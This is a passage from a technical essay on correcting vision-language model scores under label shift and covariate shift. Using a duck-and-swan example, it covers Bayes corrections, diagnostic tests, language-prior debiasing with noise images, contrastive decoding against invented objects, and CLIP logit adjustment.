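P_deploy(t|i) = P_deploy(i|t) × P_deploy(t) / P_deploy(i)

Under label shift, P(i|t) is the same in training and deployment, so we can write P_train(i|t) instead of P_deploy(i|t):

P_deploy(t|i) = P_train(i|t) × P_deploy(t) / P_deploy(i)

A generative model doesn't output P_train(i|t), but we can get it from P_train(t|i) by using Bayes' rule again, this time on the training distribution:

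P_train(i|t) = P_train(t|i) × P_train(i) / P_train(t)

Substituting this into the line above gives

P_deploy(t|i) = P_train(t|i) × [P_deploy(t) / P_train(t)] × [P_train(i) / P_deploy(i)]

The last bracket doesn't contain t, so it is the same for every candidate caption and we can drop it:

P_deploy(t|i) ∝ P_train(t|i) × P_deploy(t) / P_train(t)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". We multiply each candidate's score by its frequency ratio, then divide by the total so the results add up to 1. Lin and colleagues derive this formula for captions, and Shin and colleagues give the same one for class scores.

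At the new lake, the ratio is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 for ducks and 0.7/0.1 = 7 for swans. For the photo of the distant white bird, the model gives probabilities of 75% for duck and 25% for swan. Multiplying these by the ratios gives 0.25 for duck and 1.75 for swan. Dividing each by their sum, 2, gives corrected probabilities of 12.5% for duck and 87.5% for swan.

Besides label shift, the formula requires that every caption that is right in deployment had some probability in training, and that the model's score equals P_train(t|i). If the score contains some other prior, that prior belongs in the denominator. For instance, an ideal contrastive model has an even prior and gives swan a probability of 75% before correction. Its ratios are 0.3/0.5 and 0.7/0.5, and its corrected probability for swan is also 87.5%.

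### The same photos can support opposite answers

Under covariate shift, the probability that the photo shows a duck is still 75%, so the correction would make an accurate score inaccurate.

We may not be able to tell from unlabelled photos which case we are in. To keep the arithmetic simple, we divide photos into only two groups, those that look like the distant white bird and all others. The lookalikes made up 2.4% of the training set. At the lake with 3 ducks to 7 swans, they make up 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 6% = 4.8% of photos, twice their share in training.

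Lookalikes could also make up 4.8% of the photos from a different lake, where swans are still rare but a website features twice as many distant shots, choosing them only by how they look. Three quarters of the lookalikes would still show ducks, as would about 90% of the other photos, so ducks would make up about 90% of the collection. Without labels, this collection would look identical to the one from the lake full of swans, but a model that always answers "duck" would be right about 90% of the time on the website's photos and 30% of the time at the lake full of swans.

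*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even with perfect knowledge of the training distribution and the distribution of deployment images, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(label given image) there. Assuming label shift is enough, and so is assuming covariate shift, but the two assumptions give different answers. No method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled images can therefore work for every kind of shift, and every such method relies on an assumption about the shift, even if the assumption is unstated.

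### Causes and effects

Knowing how the data came about helps identify the kind of shift. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argue in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that the process by which a cause produces an effect usually doesn't depend on how common the cause is. P(effect given cause) should therefore stay the same when the cause becomes more frequent, but P(cause given effect) can change because it also depends on how common the cause is.

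A classifier that reads handwritten digits predicts a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. This is called anticausal prediction. If people start to write more 7s, the 7s look the same as before, so this is label shift. When a model predicts an effect from its cause, we should expect covariate shift instead. Medical diagnosis is anticausal, and Lipton and colleagues point out that it would be a mistake to assume covariate shift there, since that means assuming P(pneumonia given cough) stays fixed. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic that probability may rise a lot.

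The evidence for this principle is indirect. If it holds, extra unlabelled inputs should help a model that predicts causes but not one that predicts effects. Schölkopf and colleagues tested this prediction against published regression results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven datasets they classed as anticausal, and usually made little difference on the nine they classed as causal. But they sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and nine datasets are too few to rule out a small benefit.

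### Which assumption suits captions?

The principle supports both kinds of shift for captions. A swan on the water produces the photo, which favours label shift. But the person who writes the caption usually looks at the photo first, so the image also produces the caption, which favours covariate shift. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses data that fit a model in either direction. It finds that the better choice depends on how the model is parametrised, how many samples there are and how the distribution shifts, so there is no general rule for choosing.

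Whether to assume label shift or covariate shift seems to depend on what we want the caption to get right. If we want to know which bird was on the water, label shift is the natural assumption, because the species was settled before anyone took the photo. When there are more swans on the lake, an ambiguous photo is more likely to show one. If we want to predict what a stranger would write after seeing only the photo, covariate shift fits better. The stranger knows nothing about the lake, so they will call a blurry white bird a duck about as often as before. Someone who knows that the lake is full of swans would write "swan" more often, and predicting their caption would again amount to predicting the species.

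In the caption "a gorgeous photo of two swans", the swans were there before the photo, while "gorgeous" is a reaction to it. Label shift therefore makes more sense for nouns that name things in the scene than for comments, style and mood.

*Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Han, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also defends assuming label shift for CLIP, but for a different reason. It argues that CLIP learned from such varied sources that its training images cover most deployment images, which leaves label shift as the main problem. The premise is plausible, but I think it supports a weaker conclusion. Good coverage makes covariate shift less harmful, because the model has already learned what to call such images, but it doesn't show that swans look the same in training and deployment, as label shift assumes.

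### Tests that need a small labelled sample

Labelling a few hundred deployment photos can reveal more about which kind of shift has occurred than reasoning about causes. Lipton and colleagues prove that under label shift, a frozen classifier's recall for each class stays the same. This is because the classifier's answer depends only on the image, and images within each class look the same as before. If the model recognised 80% of the swans in held-out training photos, it should recognise about 80% at the lake, however many swans live there. It should also mistake swans for each other class at about the same rate as before. If recall drops to 50%, the swan images look different, perhaps because of fog.

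With 100 labelled swans and a recall of 80%, the standard error is 4 points, so this test detects only changes of about 8 points or more. We also have to pick the photos without looking at the model's answers. If we label only photos that the model calls "swan", the sample leaves out every swan it missed, and the measured recall is 100%.

To test for covariate shift, we check calibration instead. A score that equals P(label given image) in training stays calibrated under covariate shift, but becomes miscalibrated by a predictable amount under label shift. At the lake with 3 ducks to 7 swans, the share of swans is 7 times what it was in training and the share of ducks is 1/3 of what it was, so the odds of swan are 7 ÷ 1/3 = 21 times what the training scores imply.

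| Model's score for duck | Share that are ducks under covariate shift | Share that are ducks under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 99% | 99% | 82.5% |

A small sample is enough to tell the two shifts apart because the expected counts differ so much. Among 20 photos with a score of about 75%, we would expect 15 ducks under covariate shift and 2 or 3 under label shift. If the odds change by a factor of 21 at one score but hardly at all at another, something other than the frequencies has changed.

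A failed calibration test doesn't always rule out covariate shift, because a calibrated score can differ from P(label given image). Suppose the model gives a 75% probability of "duck" to two kinds of photo, and ducks appear in 95% of the first kind and 55% of the second. If both kinds are equally common in training, the score is calibrated. If only the second kind appears in deployment, the model looks overconfident, although P(label given image) hasn't changed for any photo.

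Sometimes we already have a correction, for example because volunteers have counted the birds. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (Choi, 2026) describes how to check it one labelled photo at a time. For each photo, we divide the corrected probability of the true label by the original probability, and we keep a running product of these ratios. For our ambiguous photo, the ratio is 0.875/0.25 = 3.5 if the bird is a swan and 0.125/0.75 = 1/6 if it is a duck. Once the product exceeds 20, we accept the correction. Three such photos of swans in a row would be enough, since 3.5³ is about 43.

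If the original scores are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, so we can check it after every photo. We can also save labels by choosing ambiguous photos, because a sharp close-up has a ratio near 1 and barely changes the product. But we must choose the correction before we see the labels. Passing the test also doesn't show that 3 to 7 is the right ratio, since a milder correction in the same direction might pass too.

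Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, test both assumptions without a proposed correction. They measure change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and use the fact that the total change splits up in two ways:

total change = change in label frequencies + change in images given the label

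total change = change in images + change in labels given the image

Label shift means the last term in the top line is zero, and covariate shift means the last term in the bottom line is zero. To test for label shift, they shuffle the tags "training" and "deployment" among examples with the same label. If the appearance of each class hasn't changed, the shuffled data should look much like the real data. To test for covariate shift, they replace the deployment labels with random draws from an estimate of P(label given image) and check whether the real labels look different from the draws. The shuffling test controls the rate of false alarms when the labels are discrete, but the covariate shift test is only as reliable as the estimate it uses.

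None of these tests requires access to a model's weights, so they should carry over to vision-language models that provide probabilities. However, Lipton and colleagues detected shifts with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and Choi used simulated regression data. Neither experiment measured how often a vision-language model from 2025 or 2026 would pass these tests in a real deployment. Whole captions are also harder to test than classes because few occur often enough to have a measurable recall, so it is more practical to group captions by the entity they mention.

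### What unlabelled photos can rule out

The label shift assumption can be tested without labeling the deployment photos. Under label shift, ducks and swans each have the same distribution of images as in training, and only their proportions change. Suppose a frozen classifier answers "swan" for 10% of training ducks and 80% of training swans. Under label shift, it should then answer "swan" for between 10% and 80% of deployment photos. If it does so for 90%, and the excess is too large to be chance, the label shift assumption is false.

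A rate of 59% does not rule out a change in frequency alone, because a lake with 70% swans would produce it. Comparing the whole distribution of scores is a stricter test, since a single proportion of swans then has to reproduce every part of the histogram. *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) develops a test of whether a score behaves this way. Lipton and colleagues also suggest reweighting the training examples to the estimated deployment frequencies and comparing their image features with those of the deployment photos. If only the frequencies have changed, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error.

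Covariate shift makes no such prediction, because it allows the mix of images to change in any way. As long as the training data cover the deployment images, nothing in the unlabelled photos can contradict it. The photos can only reveal a lack of coverage. If the lake switches to thermal cameras, for instance, the training data provide no basis for determining what the new images show.

A close match to a mixture of ducks and swans is still some evidence for label shift, since most changes in photography wouldn't look exactly like a change in bird numbers. But it isn't proof, as the website with the distant shots shows. If labels are expensive, we can calculate the answer under both assumptions and label only the photos where the answers differ.

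### When neither assumption holds

In winter, snow covers the background and some species migrate, so the season affects both the images and the labels. Lipton and colleagues note that neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds when an unobserved variable affects both. This probably happens often in camera-trap data, since Jeon and colleagues found that species and backgrounds change together.

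If we know the season of each photo, we can compare winter photos from training with winter photos from deployment. Label shift may hold within each season even if it fails overall, in which case we can correct the scores separately for each season. This requires training examples of every species in every season, or a model that we trust to handle the missing combinations.

Vaz and colleagues show that we can also recover the deployment frequencies under a weaker assumption, that some score computed from the image has the same distribution within each class in training and deployment. A score based on the shape of the bird's neck might qualify, because snow doesn't change it. The score's average must differ between the classes, or it carries no information about their frequencies. We can also derive the correction using this score in place of the image, but then we lose any other information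 the image contains about that bird.

Schölkopf and colleagues ask when we can tell from the effects alone whether the causes or the mechanism changed. They find that we sometimes can, such as when the effect is a fixed function of the cause plus independent noise and the distributions meet further conditions. They call these ideas rough, and photos of birds are unlikely to meet such conditions.

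New classes cause a different problem. If geese arrive at the lake and the only candidates are "duck" and "swan", the corrected scores still add up to 100%, and every goose gets a wrong label. Under label shift, the ratio between the duck and swan scores is still correct, so the scores remain useful for photos known to show one of the two. For a vision-language model, adding "goose" to the list may be enough, because the training data may already include geese. If it contains none under any name, no frequency ratio can help, since the formula would divide by zero.

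Words can also change their meaning. When a model trained on American captions is deployed in Britain, "football" refers to a round ball. Both P(image given text) and P(text given image) have changed, even if the photos are the same as before, so unlabelled images do not reveal the change. A labelled sample would reveal it quickly. We can then keep the model and change the text, by scoring "soccer ball" wherever a British user would write "football".

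## Correcting caption scores for the language prior

Under label shift, we correct a caption's score by multiplying it by P_deploy(t)/P_train(t). For two birds, we can estimate this ratio by counting ducks and swans. It is harder to estimate for whole captions, because most sentences occur once or never in the training data, and we rarely know how often each will be right in deployment. Lin and colleagues address both problems by estimating P_train(t) from the model itself and assuming that the deployment prior is a flattened version of the training prior, in which common captions are still more common but by a smaller factor.

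### The procedure

The method requires no training, only access to the model's word probabilities:

1. Give the model the image and a candidate caption, average the logarithms of the word probabilities, and undo the logarithm. Lin and colleagues call the result the VisualGPTScore.
2. Replace the image with random noise and score the same caption in the same way. The average over a few noise images is the estimate of P_train(t).
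3. Divide the first number by the second raised to the power α, the debiasing exponent.
4. Repeat this for every candidate and pick the caption with the highest result.

As a formula, the corrected score is

P_train(t|i) / P_train(t)^α

With α = 0 the score stays as it is, and with α = 1 we divide out the whole prior. A value in between is the right correction if P_deploy(t) is proportional to P_train(t)^(1−α). The table shows the effect of α for the photo of the distant white bird. The training set has 9 ducks for every swan, and the model gives duck a probability of 75%.

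| α | Ducks per swan that this α assumes in deployment | Corrected probability of duck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 5.2 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% |

The two labels tie at α = 0.5, because the model's odds are 3 to 1 for duck and the square root of the 9 to 1 prior odds is also 3.

An α between 0 and 1 can flatten the prior but not reverse it. At the lake with 3 ducks to 7 swans, the correct α would be about 1.39, which is outside that range. If we know the deployment frequencies, it is better to use them directly.

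If we don't know them, we can choose α on a small labelled sample. Lin and colleagues try values in steps of 0.001 and keep the one with the highest accuracy. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they needed only one labelled photo per class.

Before noise images were used this way, *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) applied a similar idea to text. It gave a language model the input "N/A" to measure which answers the model favours when the input has no content. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and gives "positive" a probability of 70% when the review is just "N/A". It probably favours "positive" on real reviews too, and we can correct for this by dividing each answer's probability on a real review by its probability on "N/A".

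### When correction helps

Lin and colleagues ran most of their tests on BLIP. In the table, "blind" means that BLIP scored the captions using only noise images. The last column uses a tuned α. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Blind | Raw score (α = 0) | Full correction (α = 1) | Tuned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-Flickr | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 | 99.5 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced words | 75.9 | 93.3 | 83.2 | 95.1 |
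| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 77.1 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| SugarCrepe, added words | 70.9 | 91.0 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
| Winoground, text score | – | 27.5 | 33.7 | 36.6 |
| ImageNet | – | 18.6 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Flickr30K, prior from test images | – | 34.6 | 58.7 | 63.6 |
| Flickr30K, prior from noise images | – | 34.6 | 27.8 | 48.5 |

In ARO-Flickr, the model must pick the true caption from five candidates, four of which contain the same words in a scrambled order. Only the true caption is normal English, so the image is hardly needed. OPT, a language model that takes no images, gets 98.6%, while CLIP gets 60% with the image. Dividing out the prior removes the clue that identifies the answer, and accuracy drops to 44.5% (chance is 20%).

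*SugarCrepe* (2023) uses fluent false captions written by ChatGPT to remove this shortcut. For example, one true caption describes a duck floating near some grass and rocks, and the false one changes the duck to a swan. Lin and colleagues expected correction to help here because both captions are plausible. A tuned α helps, but full correction lowers performance by 5 to 10 points.

The blind scores explain this. Guessing between two candidates gives 50%, but BLIP gets 71–77% with noise in place of the images, so the true captions are still more probable as text. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on captions from COCO (the photo collection that SugarCrepe's true captions come from), and tested it without images. It averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, compared with 72.9% for a CLIP model that had the images.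 SugarCrepe's captions had been filtered with other models, but this removed only the clues those models could detect. On captions with an added object, one filtering model scored 46.2% and a closely related model scored 96.6%.

So the best α on a benchmark depends partly on how people wrote the false captions, and there is no reason for it to carry over to a deployment. Running the blind model on a labelled sample from the deployment is more useful. If the blind model does much better than guessing, the prior contains information about the right answer and α should be low. If it does no better than guessing, a higher α is worth trying.

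Each Winoground example has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "a person on top of the world" and "the world on top of a person". The text score counts an example only if the model picks the right caption for both images, so a blind model, which prefers the same caption both times, scores zero. This makes Winoground a good test of the correction, and full correction raises the score from 27.5 to 33.7. Tuning adds about 3 more points, but the scores vary by about 2.5 points depending on which half of the 400 examples Lin and colleagues used for tuning.

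ImageNet has the same number of test photos for each class, so here too the model gains nothing by favouring common names. Full correction roughly doubles the model's accuracy, from 18.6% to 36.2%.

The Flickr30K task is to find a right caption for each photo among thousands, and the score is the share of photos for which the top caption is right (recall at 1). Lin and colleagues raised this score from 34.6% to 58.7% using a prior estimated by averaging each caption's score over all the test photos. With three noise images instead, full correction lowered the score to 27.8%, and only a much lower α of 0.427 improved it, to 48.5%. On COCO, full correction with noise images raised the score from 19.7% to 24.4%, compared with 46.2% when the prior was estimated from the test photos.

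Averaging a caption's score over the test photos needs no extra computation if the scores already exist, but I would not do it on a skewed deployment. At a lake full of swans, the caption "a swan" scores well on most photos, so its average is high. Dividing by that average penalises the caption because swans are common at the lake, when the correct adjustment is to favour it. Flickr30K doesn't have this problem, because each caption belongs to one photo.

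BLIP also has a separate output trained to judge whether an image and a text match. On Flickr30K, that output reaches 88.8%, far above any corrected caption score. On Winoground and ImageNet, the matching output is close to the corrected caption scores (35.5 against 36.6 with a tuned α on Winoground, and 37.4% against 40.0% on ImageNet). If a model has a matching output, it makes sense to try it before correcting caption scores.

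The correction also worked on the other models Lin and colleagues tried. For LLaVA-1.5, one noise image and α = 1 raised the Winoground text score from 36.3 to 44.3. For two versions of BLIP-2, full correction added 5 to 6 points. These models are all from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results how much a model from 2025 or 2026 would gain.

### Why it also helps on the training data

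Full correction also helped on the 1,000 pairs from BLIP's own training data, where there was no shift to correct. It raised the share of images matched with the right caption from 37.1% to 71.7%. If the raw score equaled P_train(t|i), one might expect α = 0 to be best.

To describe the modelling error that they suspect, Lin and colleagues write BLIP's score as

score = P_train(t|i) × P_train(t)^β

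where β is an unknown positive number. Averaging this score over training images gives P_train(t)^(1+β), so the estimated prior is exaggerated as well. To get back to P_train(t|i), we have to divide the score by P_train(t)^β. That is the same as dividing by the estimated prior raised to the power β/(1+β). With β = 1, for example, the best α is 0.5 even though nothing has shifted. If there is also a shift, and it would require an exponent of α̂ for a perfect model, the best α becomes (α̂ + β)/(1 + β).

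The formula fits the data only roughly. The best α for the 1,000 pairs was 0.733, which corresponds to a β of about 2.7. A model with that β would turn the duck's correct odds of 3 to 1 into more than 1,000 to 1. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with 100, 2,000 and 5,000 pairs, and the best α for these corresponds to a β anywhere between 1.2 and 5.3, although β is supposed to be a fixed property of the model. (The accuracy they report for the tuned α on 1,000 pairs, 85.7%, also looks out of line. It is 14 points above full correction, while in the other three sizes tuning adds only 1 to 3 points.)

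I think much of the gain has a simpler cause, which applies even to a perfect model. In this test, each of the 1,000 captions is right for exactly one image. Suppose we draw ten pairs from the duck-and-swan training set and get nine captions that say "duck" and one that says "swan". For the photo of the distant white bird, there is a 75% chance that the right caption is one of the nine duck captions, or 8.3% for each. The swan caption has a 25% chance, so it is the best single guess. But the raw score gives 0.75 to every duck caption and 0.25 to the swan caption. This counts the frequency of ducks twice, once in the score and once in the number of duck captions on the list. Dividing by the prior corrects this, giving 0.75/0.9 = 0.83 for each duck caption and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for the swan caption, which is the correct ratio of 1 to 3.

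BLIP's low raw score on its own training pairs is therefore weaker evidence of modelling error than it seems. Under either explanation, a gain from correction doesn't prove that caption frequencies have shifted, because we should expect one whenever each candidate caption belongs to one image, as in COCO and Flickr30K. If the candidates are instead a fixed list of labels, and some are right much more often than others, there is no double count, and dividing out the prior can make results worse.

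### Noise images as a stand-in for the prior

P_train(t) is by definition the average of P_train(t|i) over all training images, so it can be estimated by averaging over a sample of them. But a caption about a swan probably has a tiny score on nearly every image and a large one on the few that show swans, and a small sample will often contain no swans or too many. If noise images are used instead, the caption fits none of them, so its scores vary less.

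Lin and colleagues compared training images with noise images on Winoground. The text score was 32.2 with three training images, 35.2 with 1,000 training images, and 36.0 with three noise images. Using more noise images barely changed the score. They picked the best α on the test examples themselves, so all of these scores are a little inflated.

The best α was about 0.82 with three noise images and 0.96 with 1,000 training images. Since a common caption has no advantage on Winoground, an accurate prior should work best at α = 1. The lower value for noise images suggests that they exaggerate how much captions differ in frequency, and that tuning α compensates for this. This exaggeration would also explain why full correction with noise images did so badly on Flickr30K.

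More fundamentally, a noise image still has content that a caption can describe. It is unlike anything most models have trained on, and we don't know how they treat it. A model might give "abstract grey background" a higher probability because it describes the noise fairly well, not because the phrase is common. The estimated prior would then be too high for captions about textures and too low for captions about people. One can check for this by comparing the estimated prior with an average over a few hundred ordinary photos from varied sources.

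### Scores averaged over length

The VisualGPTScore averages over the words, so it isn't the probability of the caption. If a caption has five words with a probability of 0.2 each, adding five predictable words with a probability of 0.5 each lowers the probability of the whole caption by a factor of 32 but raises the averaged score from 0.2 to 0.32. A longer caption can therefore score higher just because it contains stock phrases.

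Whether a caption's score is its total probability or an average over its length matters a great deal in SugarCrepe's tests with added words, where the false caption is the longer one. In one example, the true caption says that a man kisses the top of a woman's head, and the false caption adds a flower in his hand. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues scored such pairs with the language model LLaMA, without images. The true caption scored higher in 92.0% of the pairs with an added object when they used the total probability, but in only 16.3% when they averaged over length.

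Correction removes some of this effect. A phrase like "in his hand" is predictable with or without the photo, so it also raises the caption's score on noise, which the correction divides by. This may be why the tests with added words gained the most from a tuned α, at 6.4 points.

Averaging also causes errors when we apply known deployment frequencies. If "a white duck" is three times as probable as "a white swan", its averaged score is only 1.44 times as high (the cube root of 3, since each caption has three words). Multiplying 1.44 by the true duck-to-swan frequency ratio of 1/9 then gives swan a probability of 86%, when the right answer is 75%. So we should apply known frequencies to the full product of the word probabilities and use averages only when the prior is averaged too.

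### Rare captions

Full correction tends to favour rare captions too strongly. Since P(t|i) can't be more than 1, the corrected score P(t|i)/P(t) can't be more than 1/P(t). A caption that makes up a tenth of the training data can score at most 10, while one that occurs once in a million can score up to 1,000,000. Small errors in the estimated prior also matter more for rare captions. If the true prior is two in a million and we estimate one in a million, the score doubles. Priors this small are difficult to estimate from a model.

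Pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the fully corrected score, has long had this problem in the study of word associations. One remedy is PMI^k, which raises the probability of the pair to a power k before dividing by the two separate probabilities. Lin and colleagues show that correcting with exponent α ranks captions in the same order as PMI^k with k = 1/α. For α = 0.5, k is 2, and the score to compare is P(t|i)²/P(t). This is 0.75²/0.9 = 0.625 for the duck and 0.25²/0.1 = 0.625 for the swan, so they tie as before.

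Bad estimates for rare captions are another reason to keep α below 1, even if we believe that all captions are equally likely in deployment. They also make the tuned value hard to interpret. A best α of 0.7 could mean that the deployment prior is partly flattened, or that it is completely flat and the lower exponent protects against the bad estimates.

### Finding an image for a caption

When we search for an image that fits a given caption, neither the caption's prior nor the extra factor P(t)^β can change the order, because the caption is fixed. The order can still depend on how likely each image was to begin with. Lin and colleagues assume that all images are about equally likely, in which case the raw score P(t|i) needs no correction.

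The results are consistent with this. When BLIP searched for images on Flickr30K, the uncorrected score ranked the right image first for 76.8% of captions, about as often as BLIP's matching output (77.8%). When BLIP searched for captions instead, the uncorrected score ranked a right caption first for only 34.6% of images. On Winoground, the uncorrected score was better than the matching output at choosing images, with 21.5 against 15.8.

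This assumption can fail. If most users of a search engine want studio photos, a blurry snapshot should start with a lower probability. Dividing by a language prior won't account for this preference, which is about images.

### Correcting a caption word by word

When a model writes its own caption instead of scoring an existing one, we can apply a similar ratio to each word as the model chooses it. One reason to do this is that models sometimes mention things that aren't in the image. In an example from *Cross-Image Contrastive Decoding* (2025), LLaVA-1.5 mentioned spectators when describing a skateboarding photo that had none. The paper attributes such mistakes to prior knowledge from the language model.

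The best-known remedy is visual contrastive decoding. At each step, the model runs twice, once with the photo and once with a copy obscured by noise. As *MAD* (2026) explains the idea, a word that depends on the photo should score much lower when the photo is degraded, while a word that comes from the language prior should score about the same. The corrected score of a word w is

P(w|i) × [P(w|i) / P(w|noisy i)]^γ

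where both probabilities also depend on the words written so far, and γ sets the strength. Papers on the method usually write α for this strength, but it isn't the debiasing exponent. If we take the root of order 1 + γ, the order of the words stays the same and the score becomes P(w|i)/P(w|noisy i)^(γ/(1+γ)). The usual setting, γ = 1, therefore ranks words as a debiasing exponent of 0.5 would, and γ = 3 corresponds to 0.75.

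This method has the same problem with rare text. A word that makes no sense in the sentence can get a high score if it is even less probable with the noisy photo. Most versions therefore add a plausibility constraint, which drops every word whose probability with the original photo is less than some fraction of the top word's, often a tenth. The ARO-Flickr result shows why a safeguard like this is necessary, since the language prior also keeps the words in a sensible order.

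*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text-generation methods, reports that contrastive decoding is effective against invented objects. Studies with stricter controls are much less favourable, especially to the version that uses noisy photos.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested visual contrastive decoding on POPE, a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" where the right answer is "yes" half the time. On one set of photos, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, where the model already said "yes" too often, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. The method seems to have pushed the answers towards "yes" in both cases, which helped only where the model had been saying "no" too often. Adding an instruction to answer "yes"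 if possible gave comparable gains.

This happened because the model mostly answered "no" when given the noisy photo, so the contrast favoured "yes". But "no" is a sensible answer when the picture is only noise and no chair is visible. The noisy photo therefore showed how the model responds to a picture with nothing in it, rather than isolating its language prior. The same doubt applies to the noise images that Lin and colleagues use for whole captions, though their gains on Winoground can't come from a general shift in one direction.

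### Tests on newer models

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of check in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, using LLaVA-1.5 and two open models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. They had the models describe 500 photos and counted the captions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the photo.

| Way of choosing words | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
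|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with contrast and plausibility constraint | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with plausibility constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Always taking the most probable word | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in whether the contrast is used. On all three models, the captions had fewer invented objects without the contrast. The constraint helps because it removes improbable words, which makes sampling more like always choosing the most probable word. Comparing contrastive decoding with plain sampling therefore makes a gain from the constraint look like a gain from the contrast.

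Bendre and colleagues also examined individual object words in the captions. On InternVL3, the contrast raised the score of 68% of the invented objects and 55% of the real ones. For LLaVA-1.5, they replaced the contrast with random numbers of a similar size, and the share of captions with invented objects fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. They counted only 80 kinds of object, so they missed any others the models invented, but this limitation applies equally to every row of the table.

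The ratio may still be a good idea, with noise just a bad way to compute it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, provide some evidence for this. They asked LLaVA-1.5 which one of five objects was present in each of 2,000 photos, and checked whether the contrast favoured the right one. With noisy photos, it did so in only 41.6% of questions. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2% with γ = 1, and to 63.3% with γ = 3. This test avoids the problem with "yes" and "no", since a general push towards "yes" can't help the model choose between five objects.

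Other kinds of contrast did better in the same test. AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image instead of adding noise to the photo, raised accuracy to 83.1%, and to 87.2% with γ = 3. Another version, which leaves the photo unchanged and adds a misleading instruction, reached 77.5%. Neither of these second runs estimates the language prior, because the model still receives at least some information from the image. The results therefore show that a contrast can help, but not that it helps by dividing out the prior. Chen and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. On one version of InstructBLIP, the misleading instruction lowered accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

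Anyone who tries contrastive decoding on a current model should therefore compare it with always taking the most probable word, not with sampling. For yes/no questions, a simpler alternative is to add a constant to the score for "yes". Bendre and colleagues did this with LLaVA-1.5, using the same constant for every question. With the best constant, accuracy on POPE was 86.9%, compared with 85.5% for the unchanged model, and all three contrastive methods they tried did worse than that. They chose the constant on the test questions, so the gain is somewhat inflated. But with only two possible answers, adding a constant to one score is the same as changing the prior odds, and it doesn't require a second run of the model.

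## Correcting class scores when deployment frequencies are known

Suppose volunteers have counted the birds at a lake and found 3 ducks for every 7 swans, and we want CLIP to label photos taken there. To correct for label shift, we multiply each class's score by its deployment frequency and divide by the prior already contained in the score. The volunteers' count gives us the deployment frequencies, but the prior is harder to determine, because CLIP's prior matches neither the class frequencies in its training data nor quite the even prior of an ideal contrastive model.

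### The prior in a contrastive model's scores

An ideal contrastive model scores a caption by its PMI with the image, which doesn't contain the caption's prior, so a softmax over class names treats all classes as equally common. But CLIP's predictions favour some classes over others. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) averaged CLIP's probabilities over ImageNet. With 1,000 equally common classes, each should average about 0.001, but the highest average was above 0.002 and the lowest below 0.0005. The paper attributes this to uneven training data, as does *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023). The latter reports that CLIP recognises 78.0% of images in the third of ImageNet classes with the highest estimated prior and 57.2% in the third with the lowest. But it estimated that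 prior from the model's outputs on labelled images, not from caption counts, so this gap would be expected whatever caused the model to favour some classes.

Direct comparisons show only a weak link between training counts and CLIP's scores or predictions. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.09 between how often a word occurs in LAION-400M and its average CLIP score on ImageNet images, so frequency accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Wen and colleagues also found almost no relation between how often a class occurs in the captions and how often CLIP predicts it.

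Some of the skew seems to come from the wording of the class names. Shin and colleagues tested OTTER, their method for evening out predictions, on five datasets with two kinds of prompt. When the prompt was "a photo of a" followed by the class name, OTTER raised accuracy by 5.3 points on average. With descriptions written by a language model, CLIP was more accurate before correction, and OTTER added only 2.3 points. The classes were equally rare in the training data in both cases, so rarity alone can't explain the difference.

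We therefore shouldn't divide a contrastive model's scores by counted caption frequencies. At a lake with equal numbers of ducks and swans, an ideal contrastive model correctly gives the distant white bird a 75% probability of being a swan. Dividing by the training frequencies, 0.9 for ducks and 0.1 for swans, would multiply the odds of swan by 9 and raise the probability to 96%. Instead, we need to measure the model's own bias and divide by that.

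### Logit adjustment

Let b be the model's implied prior, meaning the mix of classes for which its scores would be right without any correction. Logit adjustment removes b and puts the deployment frequencies in its place:

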